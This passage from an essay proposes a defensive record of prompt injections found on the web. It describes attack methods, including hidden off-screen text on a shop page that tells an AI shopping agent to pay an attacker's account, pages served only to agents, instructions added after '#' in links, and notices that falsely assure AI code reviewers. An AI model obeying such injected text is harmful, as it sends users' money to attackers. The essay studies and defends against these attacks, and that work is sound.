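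Some attacks also keep working for a long time. LLMail collected its attacks between December 2024 and April 2025, using two models that were small even then. When the organisers replayed them on newer models, they worked 47% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5. They also worked 32% of the time on Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injections, although its rate in earlier tests was below 5%. Models have improved since. In Dziemian and colleagues' reruns, 45% of the selected attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor. But many companies keep using older or cheaper models, and attacks that fail on the newest models can still work on those.

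Publication can also make an attack stop working sooner. Attacks on some flaws in ordinary software multiplied after disclosure, but Cline fixed its flaw only because it was disclosed. The company had ignored Khan's private messages for 39 days, then removed the vulnerable sorter about half an hour after the article appeared. However, Cline deleted the wrong publishing key, so the stolen one still worked eight days later.

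Defenders clearly gain something, but it is hard to say how much. After LLMail's first phase, the organisers blocked close paraphrases of the attacks they had collected and improved their other defences. In the second phase, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were combined, but the organisers had changed too many things at once to tell how much the collected attacks had helped. The attackers had also adapted. The updated text classifier caught 68% of the first phase's attacks that triggered the email tool, but only 49% of the second phase's. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public test set, lists judging a defence only by the test set's stored attacks as an unsuitable use.

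A collection can also harm defenders who train on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attacker who offers a dataset with a hidden backdoor and promises that it will improve test scores. This danger comes from accepting data from strangers, so keeping the collection private wouldn't remove it.

On balance, the argument that publication helps attackers is strong for fresh attacks with proof that they work, and weak for most of what web scans find. An attacker needs only one text that works today, while a defender benefits from a wide variety, including old texts. Large developers could get dangerous texts privately. Publication adds access for small companies and independent researchers, who might not be approved for private sharing.

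### What researchers and companies have chosen to publish

The LLMail organisers released every text. They acknowledge that attackers could use the collection but cite the second phase as evidence that it helps defenders. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), about a jailbreak, argues that secrecy gives little protection when anyone who can write a prompt can carry out the attack. Its researchers told OpenAI first and removed harmful examples from the published prompts. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), about attacks that retrain a model to drop its safety rules, also favours disclosure because determined attackers would probably discover the method themselves.

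*ADVERSA* (2026) makes a different decision about equally accessible techniques. Its successful jailbreaks used well-known pretexts, such as claiming an academic purpose. The paper names the pretexts but withholds the exact wording, arguing that publishing it would help attackers more than research. Exact wording helps attackers to the extent that it saves them work, and LLMail's hundreds of failed attempts suggest that it can save a lot.

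Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) withhold the prompts, templates and code behind *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* from the public but let approved auditors and researchers examine the evidence. They want to avoid spreading usable techniques and to stop developers from tuning models to the test. Their attacks all come from existing papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so the concern about tuning seems stronger. For a record of observed injections, that concern would justify keeping a held-out test set but not withholding everything.

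Others publish part of what they have. According to *LLMail-Inject*, Gray Swan released only weak attacks, and Bazinska and colleagues published only some of the lower-quality attacks among the 194,331 they collected. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) offers templates with the harmful requests removed, so others can study their structure. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), which studies injections that wait for a trigger, holds back its dataset until every affected company has had time to respond. It offers its detector and an attack template generator to vetted researchers on request.

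Companies can take a long time to respond to reports of attacks. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports writing to Anthropic in April 2026 and again in May without getting meaningful feedback. The researchers still delayed publication, because they consider such attacks "inherently complex to fix". A public record that waited for a complete fix before publishing an attack might never publish it.

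Nearly all of these decisions concern texts that researchers or competitors wrote. If those texts stay secret, criminals may never see them. There is less reason to keep an injection secret when an attacker has already used it.

### What each kind of content gives away

Counts are the safest thing to publish, and readers need them to interpret percentages. Attackers learn little from counts. The main exception is a count so small that an attacker could recognise their own message in it.

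General descriptions of techniques are also fairly safe to publish. The most successful strategy in the late 2025 competition, inserting fake reasoning steps, worked in only 4.3% of attempts, compared with 3.2% overall. A template gives away more because it supplies most of the wording. To prevent misuse, Dziemian and colleagues only outline their five most widely effective templates, although they print short examples of more common strategies. But templates already all over the web account for most of the injections in the largest scan, so publishing them would help filter makers a lot and attackers very little.

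The decision to publish a full payload should depend more on its source than on the length or detail of its text. There is little reason to withhold a prank found on a public page. A payload that came from a private email and beats a resistant model should stay private for longer, because it may be new to other attackers and may work on many products.

Average success rates by model help buyers compare products, and the competitions have published them without the attacks. These averages also show attackers which models are weak, but an attacker with access to the models could find that out. The risk is much greater when a record links a success rate to a particular attack text, because an attacker can then pick the best text for each target. Evaluators need that link, so the case for restricted access is strongest for these records.

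Reporters' names are of little use to public readers and can expose the reporters to retaliation. LLMail replaced team names with codes, so researchers can still group the attacks by team. Codes are riskier when the contributors are real targets, because an attacker who recognised a uniquely worded injection could use its code to find everything else reported by the same company. The public version should therefore leave out both names and codes.

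## A design for the record, followed through one report

Most parts of this design come from systems already in use, but nobody has run them together, and the time limits and test sizes are proposals. In an invented example, a buyer asks a shopping agent to order a coffee grinder, and the agent opens a product page at a small online shop. The page's code moves one block of text far off the edge of the screen. The text addresses AI shoppers, claims that the shop's checkout is out of order and gives a payment link that leads to someone else's account. The agent prepares the payment, but its harness requires the buyer to approve any new payee. The buyer doesn't recognise the name and cancels.

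Nobody lost money, so this is an attempt, not an incident. Unit 42 found similar pages, including a running shoe page with off-screen text that pressed agents to buy immediately and another page whose code directed them to donate through a payment link.

### What the buyer sends

The buyer presses a report button in the agent's app, confirms that no money was lost and agrees to share the page. The agent's harness can supply most of the rest of the report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and introduces a new form. The new form has 17 to 30 fields, depending on earlier answers, and requires only six, while the longest existing form has 53. A reporter can send the result to several developers and databases at once, or download it. Developers told the researchers they also need to know the model's version and how the user accessed it.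 Most forms omit these details, but a shopping agent's harness already has them.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs and information about an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. An agent's written reasoning can help explain why an injection succeeded, but it may contain private details. In this design, the record therefore includes only the steps from opening the page to the cancelled payment. The agent's maker keeps the full log for 90 days.

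Before anything leaves the buyer's device, the software removes cookies, the basket number in the page's URL, and the buyer's name and delivery address. It replaces these with invented details of the same kind so that the page still works in tests, then shows the buyer the result.

The experience of urlscan.io shows why this has to happen first. The service opens suspicious web addresses and stores the full address, a screenshot and the page's code. Positive Security's *urlscan.io's SOAR spot* (2022) reports that anyone could search the public scans and find password reset links, invoices and requests to sign contracts. Some companies' security tools were submitting links from incoming email as public scans by mistake. Positive Security emailed test links to 23 people whose addresses it had found in the scans, and nine of the links appeared on urlscan.io. An attacker could have requested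 a password reset for one of these people and read the link from the public scan. The record should therefore keep every new page private by default. Even a page stripped of personal details should never become public, because automatic removal will miss some of them.

### Checking the page and grouping the text

The buyer's copy of the page is the main evidence, because the shop may show the hidden text only to AI agents. *A Whole New World* (2025) explains that a website can identify agents by their browser details and network traffic. The record's software therefore visits the shop twice, once with an ordinary browser and once as a decoy agent. In the example, only the decoy gets the hidden text.

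Comparing the copies also protects the buyer. Words that appear only in the buyer's copy may be personal details the software missed, or a mark the attacker added to find out who reports, so the operators don't publish them. If the whole text had appeared only in the buyer's copy, the entry would stay unconfirmed. The comparison is one of the less tested steps, since decoys that behave like agents exist only as small experiments.

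The software then looks for a matching template, using the 75% similarity threshold of Khodayari and colleagues. Suppose similarity means the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both texts, and each text has 20 distinct words. If an attacker replaces two words with new ones, the texts share 18 of 22, or 82%, and the software merges them. If the attacker replaces three, they share 17 of 23, or 74%, and the software starts a new template.

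The method works on text that people copy carelessly, but it is easy to evade. A reviewer should therefore look at near matches, and the software should link entries that send money to the same account. For example, the $5,000 PayPal request that Unit 42 reported appeared on two domains. The coffee grinder text matches a template from two other shops.

### Running the attack again

The operators next test the text on several models. They give an agent the buyer's task, the saved page and a fake payment tool, on a network that connects only to the models. A program counts the attack as successful when the agent calls the payment tool with the attacker's account as payee. The fake tool doesn't require approval, so the test measures the model without the safeguard that protected the buyer. The operators also run the page with the hidden text removed, to check that the agent doesn't pay that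 account for some other reason.

Suppose the attack works in 11 of 20 tries on model C, 3 of 20 on model B and 0 of 20 on model A. A real entry would give each model's full name and version. Model A clearly resists the attack better than model C, but an attack that succeeds 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 20 tries, so no entry should call a model immune.

Testing three models with and without the hidden text takes 120 runs. Testing each template once, instead of every report, keeps the number of runs down. Zscaler ran a similar test on one live page, and Khodayari and colleagues replayed 100 live texts on models without tools. Whoever runs the record would have to do both routinely.

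### What the entry contains

Unit 42 describes each case with six fields: the site, the text, the attacker's intent, the delivery method, the jailbreak method and the severity. Readers also need to know who placed the text, whether it worked and when anyone last saw it.

| Field | In the example | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and template numbers | A new entry under an existing template | Public |
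| First and last sighting | Day 0 and day 3 | Public |
| Place in the page | Product description, off screen | Public |
| Related CVE numbers | None | Public |
| Site address | The product page, defanged | Defenders, later the public |
| Exact text, with the attack marked | In a separate file | Defenders, later the public |
| Receiving account | A payment link | Defenders |
| Saved pages, without personal data | The buyer's copy and the decoy's | Evaluators |
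| Task, tools and permissions | Buy a coffee grinder, with a browser and a payment tool | Evaluators |
| Contributor number and original source | A random number, and the agent maker's app | Operators |
| History | Every change of label, with its date | Public |

The entry also has four separate labels, and each value has its own date, source and confidence level. Confidence is high when two people or tests independently support the value, medium when one good source does, and low when a reviewer inferred it.

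| Label | Value | Date | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses a machine | Yes | Day 1 | Two reviewers | High |
| Who placed it | Unknown | Day 1 | Two reviewers | None |
| Who placed it, revised | An intruder | Day 9 | The shop's server logs | Medium |
| Apparent purpose | Redirect a payment | Day 1 | Two reviewers | High |
| Worked on | The buyer's agent, until the approval request | Day 0 | The agent's log | Medium |
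| Worked on | Model C in 11 of 20 tries, B in 3, A in none | Day 2 | Automated test | Medium |

The hidden "cabbage" request that Unit 42 found shows why these labels should be separate. It is on a blog owned by Bailey, who describes such text in *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well* as a protest meant to waste the money of companies that copy writing without permission. The entry would record that the text is addressed to a machine, that the site's owner placed it and that its purpose is protest. The "worked on" field would be empty. A filter company could then remove the request without treating the blog as dangerous.

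The purpose label has to allow several values. Unit 42 found a personal website with prompts meant to keep some AI systems out and to persuade others that its owner was an excellent job candidate.

### Notices and the three levels of access

On day 1, once two reviewers have confirmed the text, the operators write to the payment company, the hosting company and the shop. They include a saved copy because an ordinary browser would show the shop's owner only the clean page. If the owner turns out to be the attacker, the notice could prompt them to remove the evidence, but the record already contains a copy. On day 2, the operators send the test results to the maker of the buyer's agent and the developers of models B and C. Longpre and colleagues have obtained commitments from several organisations to receive reports through their form, but small shops would need individual messages.

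Registered defenders are companies that filter web pages or email and have proved their identity. They receive the exact text, the address and the receiving account on day 1. Unit 42 already shares findings in a similar way with fellow members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of security companies, so they can update their products.

Vetted evaluators have to explain their research and agree to security rules. From day 2 they also see the stripped pages, the test setup and the results for each model.

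On day 1, the public gets a warning that hidden text on shopping pages is redirecting payments, with advice to require approval for new payees. The shop removes the text on day 4, and the operators publish the address, the labels and the exact text that day. If the shop had not replied, they would have published on day 7, the limit already proposed for attempted theft. The public version says that the attack worked on some of the tested models but doesn't name them. Injections from private emails would stay with the defenders and evaluators for longer, and some would remain in a held-out set.

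urlscan.io has used three levels too. PortSwigger's *Public listings have made sensitive data searchable due to misconfigured third-party services* names them as public, unlisted and private. According to Positive Security, vetted researchers and security companies could see unlisted scans. Users chose the level themselves, and on the day that Positive Security checked, more than two thirds of scans were private. If reporters to an injection record had the same choice, the operators might have little to publish. They should instead explain the release rules on the form and ask the reporter to accept them.

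### Correction, appeal and expiry

On day 9 the shop's owner sends server logs that show someone logging in from another country with a stolen password and editing the product description. A reviewer changes the "who placed it" field from "unknown" to "an intruder", and the old value remains in the history.

The owner can appeal without an account, but must prove control of the site by uploading a file that the operators supply. Privacy complaints and disputes over labels need different treatment. urlscan.io's report button takes a scan offline immediately, which is right for an exposed invoice, but an attacker could use the same button to hide an attack. In this design, a privacy complaint immediately hides the saved pages, while a dispute adds the word "disputed" to the label until a reviewer answers. The operators should promise an answer within two working days, since filters may be blocking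 the shop's page while the owner waits.

The warning about the address expires 30 days after the last sighting, unless a decoy finds the text again. The rest of the entry stays, because researchers need records of old attacks too.

Corrections only help if they reach the copies. OffSeq's *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild* reproduces Unit 42's list of addresses, but without the severity ratings or the brackets that make the addresses safe. Unit 42 listed one page on Bailey's blog, in a case it rated low severity. OffSeq also lists the whole domain, under a heading that normally means evidence of a break-in, and a misspelled version of another site's domain. OffSeq credits the entry to AlienVault, another source of threat data, so some of these changes may have been made before OffSeq received it. An injection record should export the narrowest address it can, with the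 labels, the expiry date and a link to the current entry, although recipients could still remove them.

### Keeping stored injections away from AI readers

In the notice at the top of its report, Unit 42 warns AI agents off the commands and links, and also asks them to treat the page as educational and not to extract text from its images. Unit 42 shows the attack texts as screenshots, but web images often come with alternative text, a description for people who can't see them. The alternative text for the cabbage screenshot repeats the entire request.

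Such a notice is easy to add and may help with some agents. But the model receives it in the same input as the attack, as one more instruction from a web page. Only a model that follows instructions on web pages will heed the notice, and that model may follow the attack too. The model also can't verify who wrote the notice.

Attackers write notices as well. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a script containing thousands of lines that assured AI reviewers the code was safe. Cloudflare then added similar notices to 100 scripts that it knew to be malicious or abusive, and asked seven models to classify them. With 20 notices, one of the cheaper models caught 67% of the scripts, down from 90%. Of the other six, four caught more than before, one caught slightly fewer and one caught the same number.

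Cloudflare also reports that detection fell from 67% without notices to 53% when the notices made up less than 1% of a file. That comparison probably exaggerates their effect, because such files tend to be large, and the models caught only 18% of scripts over three megabytes even without notices. Still, models react differently to the same notice. With 1,000 notices, some of the strongest models returned garbled answers or refused to answer. If a record uses a model to sort reports, a report that gets an unreadable answer should go to a person and never be counted as "harmless".

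There are several stronger protections than a notice, but each has gaps:

- Encoding turns the text into a string of other characters. Attackers encode injections themselves, because models can often decode what simple filters can't. Encryption is better, although an agent with a command line could open the file if it found the password.
- Images keep the attack out of a page's text, but an agent that works from screenshots can read them. People can't search them, and blind readers need a description that may repeat the attack.
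- A separate file keeps the attack off the page that an agent opens to summarise an entry. It doesn't help if someone tells the agent to download everything.
- Access control keeps out strangers' agents, but not the AI assistant of a registered defender who has already logged in.

Existing tools bring raw attack text into defenders' systems. Filigran, which makes software for sharing threat information, has a connector to PromptIntel, a platform for collecting adversarial prompts. For each prompt, the connector stores the raw text and creates an indicator that matches exactly that text. This is convenient for searching, but an AI assistant with access to the database could read the attack.

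A public entry therefore contains only fixed labels and a reviewer's description. The exact text is in a separate encrypted file, with the password in the site's instructions, as in Datadog's malware collection. Automatic feeds contain template numbers and detection rules, and send raw text only to defenders who ask for it. The other fields need the same care, because an attacker could put an injection in a reporter's comment or a site owner's appeal. Unit 42 also describes attacks that add instructions after the # sign in a legitimate link, so the operators should cut each address at that sign and keep the remainder in the encrypted file.

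Someone will eventually have to give the text to a model, if only to test it. That model should have no real tools or private data.

### A flood of reports from fake accounts

Suppose an attacker opens 5,000 accounts, has a language model write a different injection for each, puts the injections on cheap websites and reports them all. The attacker can't use the accounts to change any labels, because users don't vote on labels. The reports would also be accurate, since each text exists and is addressed to a machine.

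But these reports would overwhelm the reviewers. Five reviewers who spend ten minutes on each report, for six hours a day, can read 180 a day, so 5,000 would take 28 working days. The reports would also distort the statistics unless the operators separately counted injections on sites without real visitors.

Reports from contributors who have done well on hidden test cases could go first, but the person who bought the coffee grinder has no such record. The agent's maker could vouch that the report comes from a paying customer, which would make fake accounts much more expensive. People who run open-source agents on their own computers have nobody to vouch for them, so during a flood of reports theirs would wait, even if these people were the first to see a new attack.

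### A rival accused falsely

A competitor could hide an injection in a customer review on the shop's page and then report it. The decoy would find the text, the reviewers would confirm it, and the test would show that the injection works. If filter companies then blocked the page, the shop would lose sales from every customer who uses an agent.

The design limits the damage in two ways. The entry records that the text is in a customer review and that nobody knows who placed it. It also marks the exact words of the attack, so a filter can remove them without blocking the page. But if the competitor had stolen the shop's password and edited the product description, the evidence would look the same as if the shop had written the attack itself. The label would have to stay "unknown" until the owner produced logs, which a small shop may not keep.

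The competitor could instead forge a saved page and claim that the shop shows the text only to certain agents. A visitor can't prove to others what a server sent over an ordinary encrypted connection, so the design leaves such reports unconfirmed until a decoy or a second trusted contributor receives the text. This protects the shop, but a real attack may never be confirmed if the attacker shows each text to only one victim.

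### A leak from a vetted evaluator

Someone who stole an evaluator's password could download attack texts and a list of the models each one works on. The theft would reveal little new about the texts that are already public, but the thief would no longer need to test them on each model. The held-out set would also become useless, because developers might train on it without knowing where it came from.

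This risk grows with every approval. If each evaluator has a 2% chance of a leak in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with ten evaluators and 45% with 30. The operators could reduce the damage by running most tests themselves, so that an evaluator submits an agent and gets back scores, much as Gray Swan does with its private set. They could give different subsets to evaluators who need the texts, which would help trace a leak.

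After a leak, the operators should immediately send the affected texts to all registered defenders and replace the held-out set. But a thief might never publish the texts. The first sign of the leak could then be a model that does suspiciously well on the private tests, and a real improvement could produce the same scores.

### Loss of funding

If the money ran out, the website might stay online for years with nobody answering appeals or checking whether attacks were still there. The shop could remain on other companies' blocklists long after it had removed the text. Warnings about addresses therefore expire unless someone renews them. If the staff left, the last warning would lapse within 30 days, at least in software that enforces the expiry date.

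Another organisation could take over the public entries from a downloaded copy. The private material is harder to transfer because contributors agreed to give it to one set of operators under particular rules, and they may not trust a successor that depends on a government or a security company. The operators should name a successor on the reporting form from the beginning and promise to delete the private material if that organisation declines. Deletion would protect the contributors, but evaluators would lose the held-out set and the saved pages they need to rerun old attacks.
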